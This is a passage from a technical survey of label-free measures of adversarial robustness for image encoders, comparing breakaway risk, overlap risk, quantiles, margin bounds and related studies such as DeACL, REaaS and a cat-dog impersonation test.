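| Uneven risk | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 40 | 0.05% | 20% |

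The encoder with even risk has the better average, but every attacked image has other images closer to it than its original. With the uneven encoder, two attacked images have no closer images and most have only one, while a single attacked image accounts for 40 of the 50 closer images. The uneven encoder is better for a photo search that returns one result, because it still finds the original for two of the attacked images. If the search returns the ten closest images, the even encoder is better because the original is always among them.

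Rounding can hide such failures. In a collection the size of PASS, the breakaway risk would be about 0.00007% even if every attacked image had one closer rival. The benchmark reports the risk for the loss-based variant of MoCo v2 as 0.000%, although 35.6% of its attacked images have at least one closer rival.

The cosine condition helps explain why nearest-neighbour accuracy is so easily lost. If another image is only a tenth as far from the original as the attacked image is, the attacked image ends up closer to that image than to the original whenever their directions from the original differ by less than 87°. An attack that avoids almost the whole collection can therefore end up closer to one of the original's nearest neighbours than to the original, and a collection of 1.4 million images is likely to contain neighbours that close.

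The same few images may also be rivals for nearly every attacked image. In high-dimensional spaces, some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that distances in such spaces tend to be similar, so a little noise can change which point is nearest. A point slightly nearer the centre of the data can then become the nearest neighbour of many others while still far from them all.

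*GICDM* (2026) found hubs in the representations of several current image encoders. DINOv2 was the least affected, but even with DINOv2, the most frequent 1% of ImageNet images appeared among other images' five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as average. If about 560 hubs in PASS were closer than the original to every attacked image, breakaway risk would be 0.039% and nearest-neighbour accuracy would be zero, which is almost exactly SimCLR's result. Hubs are also a conjectural explanation, because *GICDM* studied clean images and the 2022 benchmark doesn't identify which images were closer than the originals.

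### The collapsed encoder

An encoder that gives every image the same representation is perfectly stable but useless. It is a good test of the measures because all distances between its representations are zero, so the scores follow directly from the formulas.

| Measure | Calculation | Score for a collapsed encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Breakaway risk | 0 < 0 is never true | 0%, the best possible |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | No other image is strictly closer | 100%, the best possible |
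| Overlap risk | 0 < 0 is never true | 0%, the best possible |
| Universal quantile | 0 ≤ 0 is always true | 100%, the worst possible |
| Relative quantile | 0 / 0 | Undefined |
| Adversarial margin | 0 / 0 | Undefined |
| RVCL certified radius | The original is never strictly more similar than the negative | 0, the worst possible |

The universal quantile correctly flags the collapsed encoder only because its formula counts ties. If the formula used "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", the collapsed encoder would score 0%, the best possible result.

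All these measures can fail to detect partial collapse. An encoder could sort images into 1,000 equally common groups, give every image in a group the same representation, and almost never change an image's group under attack. Its universal quantile would be about 0.1%, because only one pair in 1,000 has a distance of zero. It would also do extremely well on breakaway risk, nearest-neighbour accuracy and overlap risk, and on the relative quantile and margin for images in different groups. But it would discard every difference between images in the same group, including any that a later application needs.

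Classifiers have the same problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer can't be made to change it, but isn't useful and fails to respond when the content of the image changes. The paper therefore argues for considering accuracy, sensitivity to harmless changes and insensitivity to meaningful ones together.

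Jacobsen and colleagues also tested this on handwritten digits. They changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to make people read a different digit, which worked in 21% of cases. On those images, classifiers trained to resist small changes agreed with people less than 5% of the time. The budget of 0.3 is six times the 0.05 used in most of the 2022 benchmark, so the result is mainly a warning about large budgets.

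*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) likewise found that resistance to small perturbations can make a classifier's decisions too insensitive. But it notes that its theoretical argument implies nothing about a network's inner layers, so a separate check is needed to see whether robust encoders have the same fault.

A linear probe can check whether an encoder is robust only because it has collapsed. The loss-based variant of MoCo v2 still reaches 57.2% accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, where a collapsed encoder would get about 0.1%, so its robustness doesn't come from total collapse. But its accuracy is lower than standard MoCo v2's, which means some useful information has become harder for a linear head to extract. A robustness score alone would show the improvement but not the drop in accuracy.

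Without labels, this check is less reliable. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared several label-free measures of usefulness with the task accuracy of 260 vision models. One of them, effective rank, estimates how many directions the representations spread across, and is 1 for a collapsed encoder. Arputharaj and colleagues expect it to detect collapse reliably but not to capture quality fully, because it also counts directions that carry no information about the classes.

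The encoder with 1,000 groups can't distinguish any two images in the same group, yet its effective rank would be 1,000 if the groups' representations were equally long and at right angles to each other. Intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent ways the representations vary locally, was the most reliable predictor of accuracy in the study, but its reliability also depended on the architecture and training objective. Effective rank can rule out a total collapse when no labels are available, but a probe on the intended task gives much better evidence that a robust encoder is still useful.

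## Why a stable representation asks more than a stable classification

Petrov and Kwiatkowska argue that label-free robustness is a stronger requirement than robust classification. A classifier is robust if its answer stays the same under attack. A label-free test also requires the representation, an intermediate state of the model, to change very little. They therefore recommend label-free tests for supervised models too.

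For a linear head, the argument is correct if "very little" means less than the distance from the representation to the head's nearest decision boundary. Otherwise it can fail, because an encoder can score well on a label-free measure and still let an attacker change the class.

### The margin bound

A linear head gives each class j a score, wⱼ·r + bⱼ, where r is the representation, wⱼ is a vector of weights and bⱼ is a constant. It chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose this is class y, and let mⱼ be the gap between its score and that of a rival class j. The class can't change as long as the displacement Δ satisfies

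|Δ| < mⱼ / |w_y − wⱼ| for every rival class j

The proof has three steps:

1. The displacement changes the gap from mⱼ to mⱼ + (w_y − wⱼ)·Δ. The constants cancel out.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't be lower than minus the product of the two lengths. The new gap is therefore at least mⱼ − |w_y − wⱼ| |Δ|.
3. If the condition holds, this value is positive for every rival, so class y still has the highest score.

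*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves this result with "≤" instead of "<". The strict inequality rules out ties.

The smallest of the ratios is the head's margin for that image, the straight-line distance from the representation to the nearest decision boundary. A longer displacement would change the class if it pointed straight at that boundary. The adversarial margin is a different quantity, which compares two attacked images. Calculating the head's margin requires the head but no labels, because y is the class the head predicts, right or wrong.

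Nern and colleagues also proved a bound for heads that don't classify, such as those that estimate depth. The average increase in loss under attack is at most the average displacement multiplied by two factors, one for the size of the head's weights and one for how quickly the loss changes with the output.

### A robust class with an unstable representation

The converse of the margin bound is false. Suppose there are two classes, the weight difference is (1, 0), the constants are zero and the representation is (3, 0). The gap is 3 and the weight difference has length 1, so the head's margin is also 3.

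| Displacement | Length | New gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 100) | 100 | 3 | Class unchanged |
| (−3.1, 0) | 3.1 | −0.1 | Class changes |

The head ignores the second coordinate, so it tolerates a displacement more than 30 times as long as the one that defeats it.

Nern and colleagues found many such cases in practice. They took one encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, and fitted linear heads for three other image datasets. The table compares the share of images that met the condition with accuracy under attack.

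| Encoder's training data | Head's task | Images that met the condition | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 56.2% | 85.3% |

Every image that met the condition kept its class. But in the first row, at least 28.8% of the images kept the correct class without meeting it. These results check the theorem but don't certify the classifiers, because an attack may fail to find the longest possible displacement.

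A head can also learn to rely less on the directions that attacks exploit. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with small two-layer heads. On a standard encoder, an ordinary head was 0.2% accurate under attack. Adversarial training of the head alone raised this to 15.1%, but cut accuracy on clean images from 58.8% to 29.8%. On an encoder trained to be robust, the same head training gave 31.5% under attack and 52.3% on clean images. A fragile encoder can therefore support a somewhat robust classifier, but in this experiment that classifier was much less accurate than one built on a robust encoder.

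### Every linear head at once

Stability has an advantage that a classification test can't offer, because it covers heads that don't exist yet. Consider any linear score v·r whose weight vector v has length 1. A displacement changes this score by v·Δ, which can't exceed |Δ| in size. If v points in the same direction as Δ, the change is exactly |Δ|. Therefore

|Δ| = the largest value of |v·Δ| over all v with |v| = 1

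Limiting how far a representation can move is the same as limiting how much any unit-norm linear score can change. If no permitted perturbation moves an image's representation by more than τ, every linear head whose margin on that image is above τ will still assign it the same class.

This equivalence holds only for straight-line distance. The maximum-coordinate distance instead gives the largest change in any score whose weights' absolute values sum to 1, so choosing a distance also means choosing which heads to protect equally.

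A classification test covers far fewer directions than a test of the representation itself. With ten classes, the differences between a linear head's weight vectors span at most nine dimensions. A ResNet50 representation has 2,048 dimensions, so movement within a subspace of at least 2,039 dimensions doesn't change the head's prediction.

Another head may depend on those dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a second head's gap is 5 minus the second coordinate. At (3, 0), its gap is 5. The displacement (0, 100) does not change the first head's gap, but it reduces the second head's gap to −95 and changes that head's class.

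### Small compared with what?

Whether a displacement is small enough depends on both the head and how crowded the representation space is, but no label-free score takes the head into account.

Suppose two images have the single-number representations 0.1 and −9.9, and the head's decision boundary is at 0. An attack moves the first image's representation to −0.1, which changes its class. The displacement is only 0.2, one-fiftieth of the distance between the two original representations, so the attacked image is still much closer to its original than to the other image.

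Distances between images give only an upper limit on how far away the boundary is. The boundary must lie somewhere between two images that the head puts in different classes, so the head's margin can't exceed the distance to the nearest image in another class, though it can be far smaller.

Raw displacement can be misleading, as Nern and colleagues' results on Intel Image show. The CIFAR-100 encoder looks more robust by this measure, because attacks moved its representations by an average of 1.05, compared with 2.75 for the ImageNet encoder. But its classifier was much less accurate under attack (56.8%, compared with 85.3%). Ranking the encoders by the share of images that met the margin condition gives the same order as accuracy under attack. The comparison is rough, because the encoders differ in training data and clean accuracy, and perhaps in the scale of their representations. A label-free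 ratio such as the universal quantile could correct for scale, but not for the position of the classifier's decision boundary.

A displacement measurement also stops being valid once a developer retrains the encoder. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the whole CIFAR-100 encoder for CIFAR-10, its average displacement rose from 0.98 to 8.93. Accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 3.9%, even though clean accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2%.

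### When protection works against only one attack

The clearest evidence that these distinctions matter comes from Kowalczuk and colleagues, who tested DeACL, a method for fine-tuning an existing encoder without labels. It trains the encoder to keep its representations of clean images close to the original encoder's, and to bring its representations of attacked images close to those of their clean versions. They applied it to a DINO vision transformer, using ImageNet images, then trained linear heads for several tasks.

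They ran untargeted attacks on the representation and attacks that used the head and the correct answers to increase the task's loss. Both kinds had a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) and took 20 steps of 2/255, enough for any pixel value to cross the whole budget.

In the table, classification scores are accuracies. Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. Higher is better for both. Depth scores are errors, so lower is better.

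| Test | Standard DINO, representation attack | DeACL, clean images | DeACL, representation attack | DeACL, attack using the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| Classification, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| Classification, STL10 | 0% | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| Segmentation, ADE20k | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Segmentation, CityScapes | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
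| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Depth estimation, NYU-Depth | 1.28 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

On CIFAR-10, DeACL kept 73% accuracy under the attack on representations but only 2% under the attack that used the classifier. Segmentation shows similar gaps.

This is consistent with the margin bound. The attack on representations maximizes the length of the displacement, while the attack on the classifier maximizes how much the displacement closes the gap between classes. In the two-dimensional example, suppose an attacker can move the representation by up to 10 units along the second axis or up to 3.1 along the first. The attack on representations produces the displacement (0, 10), which leaves the class unchanged, while the attack on the classifier produces (−3.1, 0), which changes it. The bound gives no guarantee here because the longest displacement exceeds the head's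 margin of 3.

When the second attack changes the predicted class, the margin bound implies that it moved the representation by at least the head's margin. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right under the first attack but wrong under the second for at least 71% of the images. For these images, DeACL did not prevent the attacker from moving the representation that far. Kowalczuk and colleagues report task scores but no displacement lengths, so it isn't clear how far beyond the margin the attacker could move it.

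They suspect that the choice of images contributed to the failure. Earlier tests of DeACL used CIFAR-10 for training, fine-tuning and evaluation, and found more protection. Here the fine-tuning images came from ImageNet, and the only classification task with appreciable protection against the second attack was STL10, a subset of ImageNet. The fine-tuning also used a budget of 4/255, half the test budget.

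For depth estimation, the protection was weaker even against the first attack, which raised the error from 0.68 to 0.92. The attack that used the head raised it to 1.71, almost as high as standard DINO's 1.79. The protection was likely weaker because a depth estimate has no decision boundary. A small displacement in the representation can leave a classifier's label unchanged, but any movement in a direction that the depth head uses changes the depth estimate.

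The 73% figure is more relevant when the attacker can't access the head, although such an attacker could also try targeted attacks on the representation. If the head is public or the attacker can reconstruct it, the 2% figure is more relevant.

### From representation space to input space

Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, combine a displacement limit with information from the head to produce a guarantee for the whole system. They consider a company that runs an encoder on its own servers and a client that builds a private classifier on the results. The method works as follows:

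1. The client requests an image's representation and calculates a radius, R_F, within which no displacement can change the class. For a linear head, this could be the head's margin. Qu and colleagues used heads with two hidden layers, so they calculated the radius with existing certification methods.
2. The client sends the image and R_F to the company.
3. The company returns a second radius, R. No change to the image shorter than R can move its representation by R_F or more.

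Finding the largest valid R exactly is too difficult, so the company uses a binary search. For each trial value, a verification program calculates how far each coordinate of the representation could fall or rise. If Lᵢ and Uᵢ are these limits for coordinate i, the displacement can't exceed

√[ Σ max(Lᵢ², Uᵢ²) ]

If this bound on the displacement is below R_F, the search tries a larger R; otherwise, it tries a smaller one. Suppose one coordinate can change by anywhere from −1 to 2, and another by anywhere from −3 to 1. The displacement is then at most √(4 + 9), or about 3.6. The true maximum may be lower, because the two extremes may never occur together. The method can therefore underestimate the safe radius but never overestimate it.

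The company never sees the client's classifier. It needs only R_F, the threshold beyond which movement is too much for that image and that head. Label-free measures don't have this threshold.

Qu and colleagues tested the method on images of 32 by 32 pixels. With an encoder trained on Tiny-ImageNet and a classifier for SVHN, a collection of house-number images, the average certified radius was 0.011 for standard MoCo, 0.014 for an adversarially trained encoder, and 0.275 for an encoder whose training penalised layers that could greatly stretch differences between inputs. Even the largest radius is small, allowing a change of about 0.005 to each of the image's 3,072 colour values if spread evenly. The adversarially trained encoder's low score may partly be due to the calculation underestimating its robustness, since it was trained to resist actual attacks, not to make certification easy.

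### Bounds for other heads

Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, proved a bound that also covers nonlinear heads. Their encoder gives each image a probability distribution over representations instead of a single vector. They compare the distributions of the clean and attacked images by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. The bound is

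loss under attack ≤ clean loss + (M/√2) √K

Here K is the largest divergence that a permitted perturbation can cause, averaged over images, and M is the highest loss a prediction can have. K requires no labels and doesn't depend on the task.

Nguyen and colleagues chose this divergence because training an encoder to reduce a raw distance can produce a false improvement. The encoder could shrink all its representations, and the head could compensate with larger weights. The distances would fall, but the predictions would be just as easy to change.

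If the encoder outputs a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation σ in every direction, the divergence for a displacement Δ is |Δ|²/(2σ²), so it measures displacement relative to the encoder's noise. If attacks can move every image's distribution by two standard deviations, K is 2 and the added term equals M. The bound is then useless, because the loss can never exceed M. The bound is useful only when displacements are small compared with the noise.

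Using K as a training penalty worked. On CIFAR-10, under attacks with a budget of 8/255, an ordinary head on standard SimCLR had 0.6% accuracy. Adding the penalty and attacked images to SimCLR's training raised accuracy to 42.6%. The method in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* reached 40.3%, so most of the gain over standard SimCLR doesn't depend on this penalty.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for a simplified network and data made up of a few underlying features. If adversarial training leads each hidden unit to respond to only one feature, a head trained on clean data inherits the encoder's robustness. Ordinary training can produce an encoder that achieves the lowest possible loss on clean data but doesn't support a robust head.

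Zhu and colleagues approach the problem from the opposite direction and show when no head can be robust. They use mutual information, which measures how much a representation reveals about its input. Representation vulnerability is the largest loss of mutual information that permitted perturbations can cause. If I is the information that remains after the worst perturbation, and there are C equally common classes, then every head satisfies

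error rate under attack ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log C

One adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 had an estimated I of 1.08. With ten classes, this means no head could exceed 77% accuracy under attack. If no information remained, the limit would be about 30%. The networks performed well below their limits, with about 50% accuracy for robust networks and almost zero for standard ones.

The result is a necessary condition, so low vulnerability doesn't guarantee a robust classifier. Zhu and colleagues proved a link in both directions only for a simple case with two classes and a one-bit representation. Mutual information is also hard to measure, and they had to train a separate network to estimate it. Its advantage over distance is that it doesn't change when an unused coordinate is stretched by a factor of 100, whereas displacements become much longer.

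### Should supervised models face the same test?

The best reason to follow Petrov and Kwiatkowska's recommendation is that people reuse supervised models, such as ResNet50, as encoders. Unlike a test of the original classifier, a label-free test measures movement in directions that only a later head will use.

The main objection is that the test also penalises movement that no head uses. If a network will serve only one classifier, the displacement (0, 100) in the earlier example is harmless, but it could give the network a very poor universal quantile. A developer might then reject a safe model, or accept lower accuracy to remove the movement.

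Nguyen and colleagues explain how demanding too much stability can reduce accuracy. Suppose the distance between two images from different classes is more than the budget but less than twice the budget. The image halfway between them is a permitted perturbation of both. Training that pulls each image's representation towards that of the halfway image also pulls the two classes together. Few pairs of ordinary photographs are that close at the usual budgets, but the problem grows with the budget.

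When the linear head is known, the tester can meet the objection without labels by splitting the displacement into the part that lies in the span of the head's weight differences and the part orthogonal to it. Only the first part can change a gap, so the margin bound still holds with the length of that part in place of |Δ|. That length is 0 for the displacement (0, 100) and 3.1 for (−3.1, 0). The second part can affect only other heads, so it indicates the risk of reusing the encoder with them.

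The recommendation is therefore strongest for supervised models that others will build on. For a network with one permanent classifier, attacking that classifier directly is the more relevant test. This test is also necessary for a reusable encoder whenever its classifier is known, because the DeACL results show that an encoder can do well against attacks on its representations while the classifier has almost no protection.

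## Which measures predict failures in use

A developer wants to know whether an encoder with a good label-free score will cause fewer failures in an application. The margin bound can't be used to predict this when attacks move representations further than the head's margin, as they do for most ordinary encoders. The developer then has to compare label-free scores with failures in actual tests, but few studies have reported both for the same encoders.

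### The impersonation test

In one such comparison, from their 2022 benchmark, Petrov and Kwiatkowska used cat and dog photographs from Assira, a collection of 25,000 images divided equally between the two animals. For each encoder, they kept only the images that a linear probe classified correctly. They then paired each cat with a dog and ran a targeted attack in both directions, using the encoder but not the probe. The impersonation rate, where lower is better, is the share of attacked images that the probe classifies as the other animal, averaged over the two directions.

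The table gives the rates for the seven ResNet-based encoders, with ranks in brackets (1 is the hardest to impersonate).

| Encoder | 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 41.5% (5) | 76.5% (7) | 89.9% (6) |
| PixPro | 43.0% (6) | 71.3% (3) | 86.7% (4) |
| AMDIM | 23.2% (2) | 71.9% (4) | 91.0% (7) |
| SimCLR | 40.0% (4) | 74.5% (5) | 88.6% (5) |
| SimSiam | 21.0% (1) | 52.4% (1) | 80.6% (2) |
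| Nonsem | 48.7% (7) | 75.5% (6) | 85.6% (3) |
| MoCo v2 | 34.2% (3) | 62.8% (2) | 76.4% (1) |

AMDIM goes from second best after three attack steps to worst after 50, while Nonsem goes from worst to third best. The rank correlation between the two rankings is only 0.07, or 0.43 without AMDIM, so even the outcome that the measures should predict depends on attack length.

The 50-step order matters more in practice because an attacker who has downloaded the encoder has no reason to stop after three steps. The order had also almost settled by 50 steps, as the 30-step and 50-step results have a correlation of 0.96.

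### How well the measures predict impersonation

The correlations below are new calculations from the published scores. A positive value means encoders with better scores on the measure tend to be harder to impersonate.

| Measure | Impersonation, 3 steps | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap risk | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| Adversarial margin | 0.39 | −0.21 |
| Relative quantile, 50 steps | 0.21 | −0.68 |
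| Breakaway risk | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Universal quantile, 5 steps | −0.46 | 0.32 |
| Average certified radius (needs labels) | 0.64 | 0.21 |

None of these correlations reaches the ±0.79 needed for significance with seven encoders. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.54 runs from about −0.36 to 0.92, so it is compatible with no relationship or a very strong one. The test also covers only one task with two kinds of animal, and each encoder was tested on a slightly different set of images because its own probe was used to select them.

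Overlap risk is the most promising label-free measure in the table for short attacks, which makes sense because it also uses targeted attacks. Its correlation with impersonation is also 0.54 at 10 steps, the attack length used to measure overlap risk, but falls to −0.14 by 30 steps. Much of the reversal is due to AMDIM, which has the lowest overlap risk and the highest 50-step impersonation rate. Without AMDIM, the 50-step correlation is 0.09 instead of −0.32, still too weak to be useful for prediction.

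The relative quantile does worst on the long attack, even though it measures how close an attacked image gets to its target. After 50 steps, 44% of the original distance to the target remains with AMDIM and only 21% with MoCo v2, yet impersonation is easier against AMDIM. The position of the classifier's boundary could explain this. Suppose a cat's representation is at 0 and the target dog's is at 10. With one encoder, the attack reaches 5.6 and the boundary is at 5, so the cat passes as a dog with 44% of the distance left. With another encoder, the attack reaches 7.9 but the boundary is at 8.5, so the impersonation fails with only 21% left.

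The raw cosine similarity that an image reaches to its target after five steps, a score from the comparison of distances, matches the 3-step impersonation order much better, with a correlation of 0.89. Its correlation with the 50-step order is zero. Searching many scores for the best match often turns up a high correlation by chance, so this one needs confirmation on other encoders.

Different attack settings may also have weakened the correlations. The paper doesn't give the budget or step size behind its impersonation rates. Its sample images come from attacks with a budget of 0.10 and steps of 0.01, ten times the step size used for the label-free measures. The impersonation rates probably come from larger steps too. Ten steps of 0.001 left the targeted variant of MoCo v2 with 87% of the original distance to its target, but its impersonation rate at ten steps was 60%. Cats and dogs may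 lie closer together than random PASS images, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

The pattern holds when the two vision transformers are included. Across all nine standard encoders, overlap risk has a correlation of 0.59 with 3-step impersonation and −0.07 with 50-step impersonation. MAE has the lowest overlap risk of the nine and the lowest impersonation rate at 3 steps (12.5%) and 10 steps (43.2%), which fits Petrov and Kwiatkowska's description of it as the standard model most robust to impersonation. At 50 steps, however, its rate is 83.9%, higher than those of MoCo v2 and SimSiam.

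### When adversarial training makes impersonation easier

Adversarial training gives a cleaner test, because it compares versions of the same encoder.

| Encoder | Overlap risk | Breakaway risk | Impersonation, 3 steps | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, standard | 91.8% | 0.254% | 34.2% | 76.4% |
| MoCo v2, targeted | 0.0% | 0.049% | 18.9% | 76.2% |
| MoCo v2, untargeted | 0.0% | 0.001% | 15.7% | 71.8% |
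| MoCo v2, loss-based | 0.0% | 0.000% | 15.2% | 71.9% |
| MoCo v3, standard | 62.8% | 0.230% | 21.0% | 90.2% |
| MoCo v3, targeted | 9.6% | 0.406% | 38.3% | 95.6% |
| MoCo v3, untargeted | 5.7% | 0.401% | 29.7% | 95.4% |
| MoCo v3, loss-based | 4.4% | 0.285% | 22.7% | 95.4% |

Adversarial training made MoCo v3 easier to impersonate, in all three trained versions and at every attack length. At ten steps, the impersonation rate rose from 52.4% for the standard version to between 75.1% and 77.5%. A developer who looked only at overlap risk would have concluded that the training worked very well. The adversarial margin and the relative quantile also improved, so none of the measures based on targeted attacks showed this increase in impersonation.

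Breakaway risk ranks the four versions within each family in exactly the same order as 3-step impersonation does. If all orders were equally likely, two perfect matches would happen by chance about once in 576 cases, but that figure is only a rough guide because the versions are closely related. Surprisingly, this untargeted measure does better here than the targeted ones. One possible reason is that breakaway risk reflects crowding, which adversarial training may have increased in MoCo v3.

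This success doesn't carry over to comparisons between families. SimCLR has a slightly lower breakaway risk than the targeted variant of MoCo v2, but its 3-step impersonation rate is twice as high. Breakaway risk may therefore be less useful for choosing between unrelated encoders than for checking whether a change has made one encoder safer.

The improvement in MoCo v2 also has limits. The paper's abstract reports a twofold decrease in impersonation success, but this applies only to the shortest attack. After 50 steps, the targeted variant is as easy to impersonate as the standard encoder, despite an overlap risk of zero. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that fooling the trained versions requires more visible changes, which a human checker could notice, but this helps only in applications where people look at the images.

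For MoCo v3, they suggest that the learning rate during adversarial training may have been too low, although they had raised it to ten times its original value. They also note that accuracy fell less than for MoCo v2, which is consistent with milder training, and that attacks on the adversarially trained versions of MoCo v3 didn't produce the same meaningful distortions. They leave open whether transformers and convolutional networks need different forms of adversarial training. As with breakaway risk, mild training can't explain why the result got worse.

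### Predicting the damage from ordinary edits

Label-free measures have a better record with accidental damage. Liu and colleagues tested their six CLIP and DINOv2 encoders on nine kinds of edit: JPEG compression, changes of brightness and contrast, noise, and several blurring and weather effects. They began by listing five properties that a measure of stability should have:

1. Its value lies between 0 and 1, and higher means less stable.
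2. Allowing more versions of an edit never makes the encoder look more stable.
3. It is 0 when every edited version has the same representation as the original.
4. It is 1 when some set of the edited versions' representations adds up to zero, which means they point in balanced directions around the origin.
5. Rotating the whole representation space doesn't change it.

Their cosine measure is (1 − c)/2, where c is the lowest cosine similarity between any two versions of an image, and their Euclidean measure is half the largest straight-line distance. For two representations u and v of length 1, as these encoders produce,

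|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

The pair with the lowest cosine similarity, c, therefore has the largest distance. The Euclidean measure is half of that distance, √(2 − 2c)/2, which equals √[(1 − c)/2], the square root of the cosine measure. If c is 0.82, the cosine measure is 0.09 and the Euclidean measure is 0.30.

Neither measure has the fourth property. Three representations spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle add up to zero, but the cosine similarity of each pair is −0.5, so the cosine measure is 0.75 and the Euclidean measure about 0.87. Liu and colleagues therefore introduced their third measure, the smallest-ball radius, which they call DivergenceRadius:

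DivergenceRadius = the smallest r for which some centre c satisfies |f(x′) − c| ≤ r for every version x′

Here c is a point in representation space, and the versions include the original image. In the example with three representations, the smallest ball is centred on the origin and has radius 1, as the fourth property requires. They proved that DivergenceRadius has all five properties. For edits with a continuous strength setting, they estimated the radius from five equally spaced strengths, because adding more barely changed the estimate.

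They then compared the measures with the accuracy lost by two classifiers. One used CLIP without further training, choosing the class whose text description had the representation most similar to the image's. The other was a linear probe on the largest DINOv2 encoder. On ImageNet and Food101, the linear correlation between an edit's average effect on the representations and the accuracy it cost was between 0.89 and 0.94. DivergenceRadius and the cosine measure did almost equally well, so the theoretical advantage of the fourth property made little practical difference.

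The match isn't perfect, since CLIP's representations moved most under defocus blur, which reduced ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 60.1%, but glass blur reduced it further, to 59.0%. Individual images with a larger radius were also more likely to be misclassified, and a straight line fitted to half the images predicted accuracy on the other half with small errors. Fitting that line requires labels, but a developer could then use the radius to flag unlabelled images on which an edit is likely to cause mistakes.

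Each of these correlations is calculated across nine kinds of edit for one encoder and one classifier, so it shows which edits are likely to do the most harm, but not which encoder is safer. The numbers below, for two hypothetical encoders, show why this difference matters.

| Edit | Encoder A: radius | Encoder A: accuracy lost | Encoder B: radius | Encoder B: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
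| Mild | 0.04 | 1 point | 0.02 | 2 points |
| Moderate | 0.08 | 2 points | 0.04 | 4 points |
| Strong | 0.12 | 3 points | 0.06 | 6 points |

The correlation is 1 for both encoders. Yet encoder B has half the radius of encoder A and loses twice as much accuracy, so choosing the encoder with the smaller radius would be a mistake. Liu and colleagues ranked six encoders by radius but measured accuracy on only two, each with a different type of classifier, so their ranking is untested.

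The correlations also don't cover attacks, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work. An attacker searches for a harmful direction in which to move a representation, whereas an edit such as compression moves it in a direction that wasn't chosen to do harm. This fits the results of Pulfer and colleagues, whose classifier was robust to JPEG compression but not to attack.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to reduce the effect of compression, and choosing among their versions by average radius alone would have selected the least accurate one. They trained the encoder to keep edited images close to the originals and to keep the originals close to where the untuned encoder had placed them. With both aims weighted equally, the average radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%, almost unchanged. When they dropped the second aim, the radius fell to 0.01, the best in the test, but accuracy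 fell to 0.16%, close to random guessing among 1,000 classes. The encoder may have collapsed, or its representations may have drifted away from those of the text descriptions.

### Attacks that carry across tasks

If one disturbed representation harms many applications, the disturbance is worth measuring even before the applications are known. Pulfer and colleagues tested this by comparing untargeted attacks on an encoder with attacks on a specific head. They limited all the attacks to the same distortion, a typical change of about 0.01 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.

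A vision transformer such as DINOv2 outputs one vector for the whole image, called the class token, and one for each patch. The table gives results for the smallest DINOv2 encoder, attacked through either kind of output. Higher is better in both columns.

| Attack | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| On the encoder's class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| On the encoder's patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
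| On the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| On the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The attack on the patch tokens did nearly as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task. The attack on the segmentation head transferred less well and left the classifier with 40.6% accuracy. An attack on the encoder is therefore a good stand-in for attacks on several unknown heads, at least for an ordinary encoder, but it can be a poor one after adversarial training, as the DeACL results show.

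The attack on the class token was weaker on both tasks, so a robustness score calculated only from that token may underestimate the danger to an application that uses the patch outputs.

The harm done by similar attacks on other systems depends on what the application needs from the representation, as well as on how far the representation moves. Image retrieval with the smallest DINOv2 encoder almost stopped working, with average precision on the easiest searches falling from 82.1% to 0.6%. In a system that answers questions about images using the SigLIP encoder, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions, and from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers. Accuracy fell less on yes-or-no questions partly because guessing gets about half of them right.

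Pulfer and colleagues didn't report how far the attacks moved each encoder's representations, so their results don't show whether a label-free score would rank encoders correctly. Many of the scores they report under attack are also too close to zero to distinguish the encoders.

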